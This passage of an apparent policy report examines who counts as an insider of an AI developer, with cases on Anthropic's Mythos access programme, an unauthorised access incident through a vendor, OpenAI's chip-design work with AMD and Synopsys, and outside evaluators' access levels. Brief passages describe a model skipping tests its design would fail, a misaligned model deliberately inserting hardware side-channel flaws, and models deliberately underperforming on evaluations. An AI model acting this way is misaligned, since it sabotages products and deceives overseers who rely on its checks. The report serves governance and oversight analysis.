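Quartz (2026) reports that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Anthropic, the partners had asked for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. In May Anthropic relaxed the rule, allowing partners to say they were in the programme and to share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they followed the usual practice of allowing time for a fix first.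 Lawmakers had been pressing for such a change. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic shortly after it began telling partners about the new terms, and argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

Whether the partners' staff were insiders depends on the test. A security engineer at Cisco, for example, was an outsider under the employment test but an insider under the access test, at least with respect to the model. She was an outsider under the purpose test, because she was fixing Cisco's products, not developing or evaluating Anthropic's model. Under the duty test, she was an insider if Cisco's contract bound its staff. When Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms in May, it removed part of that duty, but she could still do everything with the model that she could do before. A policy that used the duty test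 to decide how closely to monitor her would have reduced monitoring even though the risk hadn't changed.

### The unauthorised use in April

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through a contractor's systems, with some guesswork and help from a member who worked for the contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch day* (2026) reports that they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said they acted out of curiosity. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when the story appeared.

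Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results of that investigation separately. The vendor incident in its August Risk Report may be the one it investigated, since both involved contractors, Mythos Preview and an outside tip in April. If so, nobody took the model weights. But that incident involved a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whereas Bloomberg described a chat group that included one employee of a contractor, so there may have been two incidents.

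The contractor's employee was an outsider under the employment test, because Anthropic didn't employ them. Under the access test, they were an insider for the contractor's systems, where they had permission to work, but an outsider for Mythos Preview, which no report suggests they had permission to use. (Under CISA's definition, they would still be an insider of Anthropic if their job gave them access to, or knowledge of, any of its systems.) Under the purpose test, the employee's assigned work may well have been internal, since AI companies often hire contractors to help train or test models, but trying out an unreleased model with friends was not. The employee was probably an insider under the duty test, since contractors commonly have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but nobody has published this contractor's terms. The rest of the group were outsiders under all four tests.

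Under the purpose test, the contractor's employee is, at least during working hours, more of an insider than the engineer at Cisco. This is odd because Anthropic deliberately gave the model to Cisco and apparently did not give it to the employee.

The employee had to follow the contractor's rules and may also have owed Anthropic confidentiality directly. The contractor presumably had to keep its systems secure and supervise its staff, under a contract with Anthropic that isn't public. Anthropic's public statement that it was keeping the model away from attackers described its plans and created no obvious duty to anyone in particular. The Glasswing partners had duties concerning their own staff, and nothing in these reports suggests that any partner failed in them. Even a very strict contract with Apple or Nvidia would have made no difference, because the access didn't come through a partner.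 The Next Web calls the episode a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. The criticism of model governance seems fair, because Anthropic was responsible for ensuring that people in a vendor's environment could reach only the models they needed.

### The US government's part

Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it launched Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned officials that large-scale cyberattacks were much more likely that year. No public source shows that officials chose the first partners.

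In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, for a total of around 120, and the White House objected. Officials cited security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about admitting more parties, according to Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

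These reports don't mention any legal power to stop the expansion. Yet Anthropic waited until June, then added about 150 organisations, twice the number in the plan the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the government, its partners and others for several weeks beforehand. Officials may have changed their minds, or struck some names off the list and added others, but neither side has said which.

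Ten days later the government did use a legal power. Anthropic had by then released two newer models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic cut off all customers to avoid problems in complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries. After the government approved, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations".

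None of the four tests divides people the way this order did. Under the order, an American engineer at a partner company could in principle have kept using Mythos 5, while a foreign researcher at Anthropic who had helped build it could not.

The government has kept a role since then. In August Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic and the government now jointly review every organisation that applies for Anthropic's highest level of cyber access. Anthropic hasn't said who decides if they disagree.

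### From chosen partners to access tiers

The release of Fable 5 changed what partners gain from access to Mythos. PYMNTS explains in *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes questions on topics such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, whereas Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way. The public can now use the model for almost anything except hacking and some kinds of science, so partners, who in April had a model that the public couldn't use, now have the privilege of a version that refuses less.

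In August Anthropic also began letting customers on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic reasoned that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm, and someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that.

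On 6 October Anthropic began offering direct access to security teams that could pass a review, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives the current rules.

| Tier | Intended for | Work allowed | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
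| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and companies' own attack-simulation teams | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | High-risk offensive tests of those systems | Up to 25 |

These rules settle many points that the Glasswing announcements left open. For the two higher tiers, an organisation must attest that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use, restricts outbound network traffic and uses phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic seems to accept this attestation without proof, though it also asks for evidence of the team's work, such as certificates or past test reports. Every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.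 Anthropic also requires data retention, except from some customers, and may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval to use Mythos for a client, and the client may receive the finished work but may not prompt the model. An organisation can't pass its permission on to contractors, so if it relies on outside testers, the testing firm should apply for itself. This rule addresses a weakness that the April incident exposed, and it means Anthropic should at least know which firms are using the model.

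Anthropic moved the first partners into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. An earlier version of the help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), adds that they can keep using the models they already had under their existing terms. Some of them might not qualify for Specialized Access if they applied today, because Anthropic now reserves it for people who test systemically important infrastructure, not for those who only run it. It is unclear whether the 25-user limit applies to them. If it does, a company that gave hundreds of engineers access in April would have had to cut that number sharply for the newer models.

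The tiers also make the access test harder to apply. In April, "everyone with access to Mythos" meant the staff of about 50 organisations. Today it includes any independent researcher who has a paid subscription and passes an identity check, which Anthropic aims to complete in two days. It would be strange to call such a researcher an Anthropic insider in the same sense as an engineer with access to the weights. A sensible test would have to set the threshold by what someone can do with the model, perhaps at Red Team Access, where Anthropic begins to require background checks.

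### The case for a head start

Anthropic argues for sharing the model selectively because defenders need time. A flaw is most dangerous when attackers know of it and the people responsible for the software don't. If everyone gets access at once to a model that finds flaws quickly, attackers can start exploiting the flaws it finds on the first day, while defenders still have to write fixes, test them and get millions of users to install them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

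The programme's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the beginning of June. By October, the number of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

But finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has itself reported to open-source projects. Of 37,966 findings, only 217, or about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34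 published reports weren't vulnerabilities.

These figures are bad, but they cover only the open-source part of the programme, which Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* is the only part outsiders can measure. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the fix never appears in the ledger. Companies with paid security staff have probably fixed a much larger share than volunteers have, though no public count confirms this. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. When it launched a further programme on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

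The head start was real, but most of its benefit probably went to organisations that could afford to act on what they learned. How Anthropic chose them is therefore more important.

### Objections to choosing recipients

One complaint is that access gives the chosen firms an advantage over their competitors. Companies that sell security products had a clear reason to want it. Nolan reports that shares in seven of them fell by between 5% and 11% when news of Mythos first got out in March, because investors feared that such models would replace their products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners about two weeks later. Zscaler, SentinelOne and Tenable were not listed as launch partners, though they may have been among the 40 unnamed organisations.

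Admission also has some value as advertising. Elisity, a network security company, announced that it was a verified participant in the Cyber Verification Program and the first firm in its line of business to say so. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* suggests that insurers and corporate buyers might start to treat access to such models as a sign of good security. A firm that Anthropic turned down could then pay more for insurance or lose customers.

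Anthropic's defenders can reply that partners were allowed to use the model only for security, and that when Apple or Microsoft fixes its software, everyone who uses it benefits. This argument works well for companies that make operating systems or browsers, but less well for CrowdStrike, which sells security. The October tiers are a better answer because a rival can now apply on the same published terms. However, they came six months after the first partners started, and a firm still needs Anthropic's approval for each product or service it wants to build on the model.

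A second objection is that a private company decided which hospitals, banks and power companies would get early protection. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give some people more access than others, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone who is refused can do about it. In April Anthropic had published little beyond a general description of the organisations it wanted. It has since published much more, including grounds for refusal. It is more cautious, for instance, about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about places where a government might force a recipient to hand over its access. An applicant who is turned down can apply again after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic.

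Unless a developer gives a model to everyone or to no one, someone has to choose who gets it. Other developers face the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and about a week later OpenAI restricted its own cyber model to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). Organisations without access also got some of the benefit indirectly. According to Quartz, US banks with access shared findings with smaller banks that lacked it.

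Involving the government makes the choice less private but not necessarily more accountable, since outsiders can't see how it and Anthropic decide. The US government also has its own interests, since it uses the model and has good reason to care more about American power stations than foreign ones. Anthropic suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body might be the best place for this kind of work in the medium term. That would address RUSI's questions more directly than a review by two parties that both have a stake in the answer.

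The third objection is that every new recipient is another place the model can leak from. Lindner said of the April incident that "it was bound to happen", and that each addition to the group made it more likely. He also concluded that China must already have had access, but the only evidence he offered was that a chat group had gained access.

His general point is right. If, for illustration, each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. But the April incident is weak support for his point, because the leak came through a vendor that Anthropic would have had even if it hadn't shared the model with anyone through Glasswing.

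Leaks of this kind are also less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off the intruder's account. Fewer approved users, short-lived credentials and products that return only results reduce the danger further, but they don't protect the findings. VulnCheck counted 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public, which leaves more than 30,000 that it hadn't, and partners have their own lists. People who have read such a list still know about holes in software that others use after they lose access to the model. CISA's definition, which covers past knowledge as well as access, fits these people better than a test based on who can log in to Mythos today.

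## AMD, Broadcom and other firms that work with a developer's models

Project Glasswing's partners, including the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, could prompt Claude Mythos Preview themselves. A chip company can also benefit from a developer's models without having access to them. OpenAI has used its models to improve AMD's chip designs, but it isn't clear whether AMD's engineers also used the models or only received the improved designs.

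### What the models did for AMD

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers work on its own chip, AMD's chips and processors that use RISC-V, an open standard. The models improved AMD's designs by up to 14% on a combined measure of performance, power and area, and some of the changes were already in designs sent for manufacturing, according to Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the 14% gain was on AMD's next flagship graphics processor, the type of chip that runs many AI models. The work fitted a year of chip development into less than five months. The models also improved AMD's new central processors by a smaller amount.

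Engineers design a modern processor by writing code that describes what each circuit should do with the signals it receives. Software then turns the code into a layout of components and wires. Two versions of the code can produce chips that give the same answers but are built quite differently. For example, a circuit that adds eight numbers one after another needs seven steps in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, it needs only three, so the chip can run faster.

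OpenAI's models rewrote circuit descriptions, and software from Synopsys, which makes chip design tools, checked the results. Such tools can estimate a circuit's speed, power use and area on the chip, and can test whether a new version still behaves like the old one. Engineers judge these three measures together because it is easy to improve one by making the others worse.

A 14% gain matters to OpenAI, which has agreed to install 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD's graphics processors. If all of them used the improved design, and the whole gain were extra performance for the same power, they would do the work of 6.84 gigawatts of the old design. The real benefit will be smaller, because 14% is the best result, not the average, and part of it may be a saving in area.

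### Which models, and who ran them

In its post, OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra as an example of its progress in chip design. The public could use models from that family by November, but AMD's project may have started before then. If it took nearly five months and finished by 18 November, it began by early July. In late August, Friar's (2026) overview of OpenAI's computing strategy, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, still presented GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's record-setting model for coding. The project may therefore have begun with an older model that anyone could use, or AMD may have benefited from a newer one before the public could.

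It is also unclear who ran the models. OpenAI's engineers used them to develop the company's own chip, and OpenAI describes the AMD work as "applying the same approach". This suggests that its engineers also ran the models for AMD and handed over the results. But in July AMD described a much closer relationship, with engineers from both companies working side by side, debugging and sharing data. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was already helping engineers write software for graphics processors. Some of AMD's engineers may well have had accounts, though perhaps only the kind that any customer can buy.

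These details determine which rules apply.

| | The model is public | The model is unreleased |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers run it and give AMD the designs | OpenAI is doing engineering work for another company | Internal deployment, with an outside company as the beneficiary |
| AMD's engineers run it themselves | AMD is a customer, perhaps with extra help | Privileged access, so the engineers are insiders under the access test |

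If AMD's engineers ran an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI would face the same questions Anthropic did with its Glasswing partners, such as how many people may log in and who checks their backgrounds. Those questions wouldn't come up if OpenAI's own engineers ran it. The model would then also meet the strict definition of internal deployment, because it would still be available only to the organisation that developed it.

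The difference between using a model directly and having its developer run it might matter little in practice. Suppose Maya, the hypothetical chip engineer, no longer has a login. Instead, she sends a circuit description to an engineer at the developer, who runs the unreleased model and sends back a better version an hour later. Maya is now an outsider under the access test, at least with respect to the model. But her status under the other tests hasn't changed, and her employer gets much the same circuit as before.

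### Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI has been clearer about Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which is built for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones). OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it had designed the chip with help from Broadcom and Celestica. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking technology, while Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. The project went from initial design to a version ready for manufacturing in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced custom chip, and attributes the speed partly to its models.

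The models were probably public ones, since OpenAI wrote that "the same models served to users" were helping to improve its infrastructure, though its engineers could have tried an unreleased model at some point in the nine months. In its November post, OpenAI said that its own engineers used the models. In its June announcement, it didn't mention anyone at Broadcom using them, and it listed Broadcom's expertise and the models' help as separate reasons for the speed. So Broadcom may have had no privileged access to OpenAI's models, although it did have access to Anthropic's through Glasswing.

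Broadcom did learn about OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI based the chip partly on its roadmap for future models. When OpenAI announced the collaboration, its president, Greg Brockman, said that building a chip would let the company "embed what we've learned from creating frontier models" in the hardware. A Broadcom engineer working on the chip might be able to tell, for instance, how much data OpenAI expects its models to move between memory and processor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about this kind of algorithmic insight, which Broadcom's staff could gain without using OpenAI's models.

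They probably couldn't infer much about the peculiarities of OpenAI's models from Jalapeño. OpenAI designed the chip to work with all large language models, and Friar reports that it performed strongly on two that OpenAI didn't make, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

Testing the chip could have exposed something more valuable, the weights of a model. In June, sample chips were running an OpenAI model called GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark "in the lab", but OpenAI didn't say whose lab. A chip can't run a model unless someone loads the weights onto the machine, so if the lab was Broadcom's, Broadcom had at least temporary custody of them. In that case, the questions about Anthropic's cloud hosts apply to Broadcom as well.

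A developer can often avoid sharing its real weights by supplying a dummy model, which has the same structure as the real one but random numbers in place of the weights. The dummy gives nonsensical answers but runs at roughly the same speed, which is mostly what a chip engineer needs to measure. It still reveals the structure, so it protects the developer's know-how less than it protects the weights.

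### Synopsys as a co-developer

On 30 September OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would build a chip design model called GPT-Synopsys. Synopsys (2026) describes a multi-year agreement to work together as "preferred partners". According to *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), OpenAI will get a licence to use Synopsys's design tools, and the two companies will share revenue and market the model jointly. An engineer will be able to give a design goal to AI agents, which will run the tools, interpret the results and change the design until they have a checked version for the engineer to review.

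The companies intend to sell the model, so AMD's competitors may soon be able to buy the kind of help AMD got through a partnership. It isn't clear which chip companies will get the model first, or who at Synopsys can use early versions.

Synopsys's engineers have a better claim to be insiders than AMD's or Broadcom's. They clearly qualify under the purpose test because they are helping to develop the model itself. Synopsys could even count as one of the model's developers. Its staff on the project would then be insiders under the employment test too, and a rule that applies to "the developer" might bind Synopsys directly. Most policies are written for models with one developer, so they don't specify how they apply when two companies build a model together.

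The arrangement also changes how engineers can check the model's work. In the AMD project, Synopsys's software gave some assurance that the rewritten circuits were sound. GPT-Synopsys will run that software itself. The tools are ordinary programs, so they should give the same answer whoever runs them. But if the model chooses which properties to test, it could leave out a test that its design would fail, and an engineer who reviews only the final report might not notice.

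### How a chip supplier differs from a customer

Most of OpenAI's customers pay it to use its models, but most of the money between OpenAI and AMD goes to AMD. Under the supply deal that OpenAI (2025) announced, AMD expects tens of billions of dollars in revenue from 6 gigawatts of chips. Installation of the first gigawatt was due to start in the second half of 2026.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares later on agreed terms. *OpenAI Strikes Landmark Chip Deal with AMD to Power Next-Gen AI* (Gonzales, 2025) reports that the warrant covers up to 160 million shares, or up to 10% of AMD. OpenAI earns this right in stages, starting when the first gigawatt is installed and continuing as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

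If OpenAI earned the full warrant, every $10 rise in AMD's share price would add $1.6 billion to the warrant's value. So OpenAI has a financial reason to improve AMD's chips both because it buys them and because it may come to own part of AMD. It has no such stake in most companies that use its models.

OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which more efficient computing leads to more capable models, which bring in revenue to pay for the next generation of hardware. Its models can now also help design chips that will run later models.

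AMD has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's secrets, because a serious leak could cost it tens of billions of dollars in sales. But OpenAI would find it hard to punish AMD for a leak, because a promise to cut off recipients that break the rules is less convincing when the developer depends on the recipient. If OpenAI broke with AMD, it could lose a large supply of chips and whatever part of the warrant it hadn't yet earned. Friar lists Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon and Cerebras among OpenAI's other suppliers, but replacing several gigawatts of chips would take time. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw Mythos from a small security firm with little loss of revenue.

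### The secrets chip companies hand over

To get the 14% gain, AMD must have given OpenAI's models access to parts of an unreleased chip's design, since they couldn't have improved the design without reading it. AMD could have sent the files to OpenAI or let the models work on AMD's systems. By July, OpenAI had also had access for several months to AMD's Helios system, a rack of AI chips that wasn't yet in commercial use. Under CISA's definition, the OpenAI engineers who worked on these machines are insiders of AMD, whether or not AMD's engineers are insiders of OpenAI.

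This is a risk for AMD because OpenAI is becoming a competitor. Friar describes Jalapeño as a "credible first-party path" alongside the chips that OpenAI buys, and writes that having a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices under control. An OpenAI engineer might spend the summer improving AMD's next flagship chip and then join the team designing Jalapeño's successor. Even if a contract forbids her to use what she learned about AMD's chip, she will still remember it, and she may not always know where an idea came from.

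Other companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, have restricted their use of advanced AI models because of concerns about privacy and intellectual property (Haslam, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*). Some large users now insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers, or on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. Nvidia was a launch partner in Glasswing, so a company can have privileged access to one model and still limit its staff's use of outside models.

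Both precautions make it harder for the developer to protect its model. A developer that keeps no data can't go back and look for misuse, which is why Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default. Air-gapping gives a chip company's designs the strongest protection, but it requires the most dangerous kind of access to the model. An air-gapped server has no outside connection, so it can't send prompts to the developer. The model has to run on the server itself, which means the developer has to hand over the weights. The customer could instead use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, but the best open models are some months behind.

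If the developer runs the model, the weights and logins stay with the developer, but the chip company still has to send the developer its designs.

### More access, less advantage

The recipient with the most access doesn't always gain the most. For an example outside the chip industry, suppose a developer lets a mathematics start-up connect its research system to an unreleased model, and the system proves a famous conjecture.

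Whoever at the start-up controls that system is an insider under the access test but probably an outsider under the purpose test, since proving a theorem neither develops nor evaluates the developer's model. The developer could argue that hard research problems help show what a model can do, but by that reasoning almost any difficult task would count as evaluation.

The start-up has more direct access than AMD may have had, but the result gives it less of a lasting advantage over its competitors. Once it publishes the proof, anyone can check it and build on it. The start-up gets the credit, some publicity and a better idea of what the model can do. AMD's improved circuits, by contrast, are going into a product that its competitors can't copy. A rule that ranked the two companies by their access to unreleased models would put the start-up first, even if AMD had gained far more from using one.

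### Whether outputs are worth as much as access

For a well-defined job, a model's outputs can be worth more to a firm than direct access to the model. OpenAI's engineers know their models better than AMD's do and may be able to use more computing power on a problem. If OpenAI runs the model, AMD gets a better circuit without training its staff, limiting the number of users or running background checks. The benefit also lasts longer than an account, which the developer can close in minutes, because the developer can't take back a circuit that is already in a finished chip.

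Access is more useful to a firm that doesn't yet know what it wants from the model. An engineer with a login can try twenty ideas in an afternoon and learn what the model is good at, even if most of the ideas are bad. She can use it for software or testing as well as circuits. If she has to send each request to the developer, she will try fewer ideas and the developer will see all of them, which matters to AMD if the developer also designs chips.

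Direct access to a model is also much more dangerous than receiving its results. Nobody can use an improved circuit to plan a cyberattack, and a few circuits are of little use for distilling a model. Anthropic lets business customers receive results from Mythos 5 without prompting it because, it argues, most of the risk comes from direct access. That is right about misuse, but it doesn't apply to competition, because a company that wants to beat its rivals only needs the result.

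Receiving a service from a developer can be hard to distinguish from having access to its model. If Maya's contact at the developer takes a week to answer and decides for himself how to use the model, she is receiving a service, but if he pastes in whatever she sends and returns the answer within a minute, she effectively has access. A rule based on who types the prompt would therefore be easy to get around.

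A rule that covered only access would also miss a developer that kept its best model to itself and sold the model's work to, say, one chip company, one drug company and one bank. Developers could easily set up such a business. The model might shape products that millions of people use without any outsider ever logging in. If safety reports were required only when outsiders got access, this developer would never have to produce one. It also wouldn't have to publish criteria for choosing its clients, whereas a security firm that wants Mythos can at least read Anthropic's conditions and apply.

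Flaws in the outputs are another gap. Hardware is harder to repair than software, because a company can't send out a new circuit over the internet. Tests that compare a rewritten circuit with the original should catch a change in its behaviour, but they can miss subtler problems, such as a chip using slightly more power when it handles certain parts of a secret key. An attacker who measures the power can sometimes work out the key. A misaligned model could introduce such a weakness deliberately, or an ordinary model could do so by accident while making the circuit smaller. The chip's users would be at risk and wouldn't know that a model had worked on it.

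A rule covering every output would be too broad, because developers use unreleased models to write code for their own public products, and everyone who uses those products would count as a recipient. A workable rule could cover only outputs that a developer produces with an unreleased model for a particular outside company, and that the company's rivals can't commission. It could require the developer to record which model it used, for whom, for what purpose, and how the result was checked. The rule wouldn't require treating AMD's engineers as insiders or checking their backgrounds, though some of them would still know things about AMD and the developer that investors didn't.

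If OpenAI used only public models for AMD, this rule wouldn't cover the work, because AMD's rivals could have used the same models with their own engineers. They might still complain that OpenAI was favouring a company it may partly own, but that is a matter for competition law, and the complaint would be the same if OpenAI's engineers had done the work without AI.

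## Outside evaluators and government testers

Outside evaluators want access to a developer's models in order to check the developer, whereas AMD and the Glasswing partners want it for their own work. Research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, test whether models have dangerous abilities or deceive their users. Under the purpose test they are the clearest insiders of all, because evaluating the model is all they do with it. But the public wants outside evaluators so that it doesn't have to take the developer's word, and an evaluator with all the obligations of an employee may not be free to tell the public anything the developer wouldn't.

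### What evaluators need

Evaluators need early versions of a model because a warning is most useful while the developer can still change its plans. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had tested early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model.

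Evaluators also need helpful-only versions of the model, which rarely refuse requests. They need to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because it can show whether the model couldn't do a task or chose not to.

Evaluators need internal documents and conversations with staff to answer questions they can't answer by prompting a model, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic provided unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI inside their companies.

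Finally, an evaluator needs to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Independence is hard to reconcile with the other items on the list, because only the developer can supply them.

### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have lacked a common vocabulary for how much access an evaluator gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

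An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds a full view of the calculations inside the model and more control over how it is trained.

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, she can calculate the probability of that answer directly from the probabilities of its words. (She still has to think of the answer, which is often the harder part.)

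A developer can give evaluators information about the model's training data, its deployment, the developer's own tests, or its safety measures. What the developer shares about its own tests can range from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels.

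| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including checkpoints, chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | Adds grey-box access | Adds white-box access |
| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, safety measures, assurances about internal tests | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds breakdown of training data, full test reports, rules on staff access |
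| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Some evaluators have had less access than even AL1 provides. Outside testers got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days, or of any white-box test of a closed model by outsiders. Later, in November, OpenAI agreed to a six-week assessment by Transluce and a four-month one by Apollo Research. It also agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

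More access creates more ways to leak or misuse a model, so Charnock and colleagues also propose safeguards. Evaluators can run even white-box tests through an interface, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can set evaluators' accounts to expire automatically, limit them to what they need and log their activity. Confidentiality agreements, staff screening and on-site reading rooms are already routine in other industries. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could offer AL2 today without much risk.

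That seems right for the weights, but it is less convincing for know-how. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several developers could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another, and expiring accounts don't help with that.

According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies three jobs for outside assessors: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that it lacks. The list describes how evaluators can help a developer, while Charnock and colleagues ask what the developer should give them. An assessor could do all three jobs without publishing anything. Practice varies widely, and Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some major companies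 gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

### Working an example through the Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the think tank RUSI after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. The main part of the framework is the Access–Risk Matrix, a table with a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

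An evaluator who will spend four weeks sending prompts to an unreleased model, for example, falls under the row for queries. That row is shown below, beside the row for access to the computing infrastructure that runs a model.

| What could go wrong | Access by prompting | Access to the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the model | Medium | Medium |
| Someone learns enough to build a similar one | Low | Low |
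| Someone alters the model | Not rated | Medium |
| Someone gets around its safeguards | High | Low |
| Someone uses it to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitive information gets out by accident | Low | Medium |
| Someone steals a login | Medium | High |
| Access continues after it should have ended | Medium | High |

The evaluator's one high rating is for getting around safeguards, which is probably part of her job. The developer can't remove this risk without making the test pointless, so it has to control what happens to her findings. Hurel and colleagues suggest a time limit on her access and an agreed procedure for disclosing them. The developer can limit her requests and review the logs to stop her, or someone using her account, from distilling the model. Security keys and a check of her employer's defences make a stolen login less likely, and her credentials should expire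 automatically after the four weeks.

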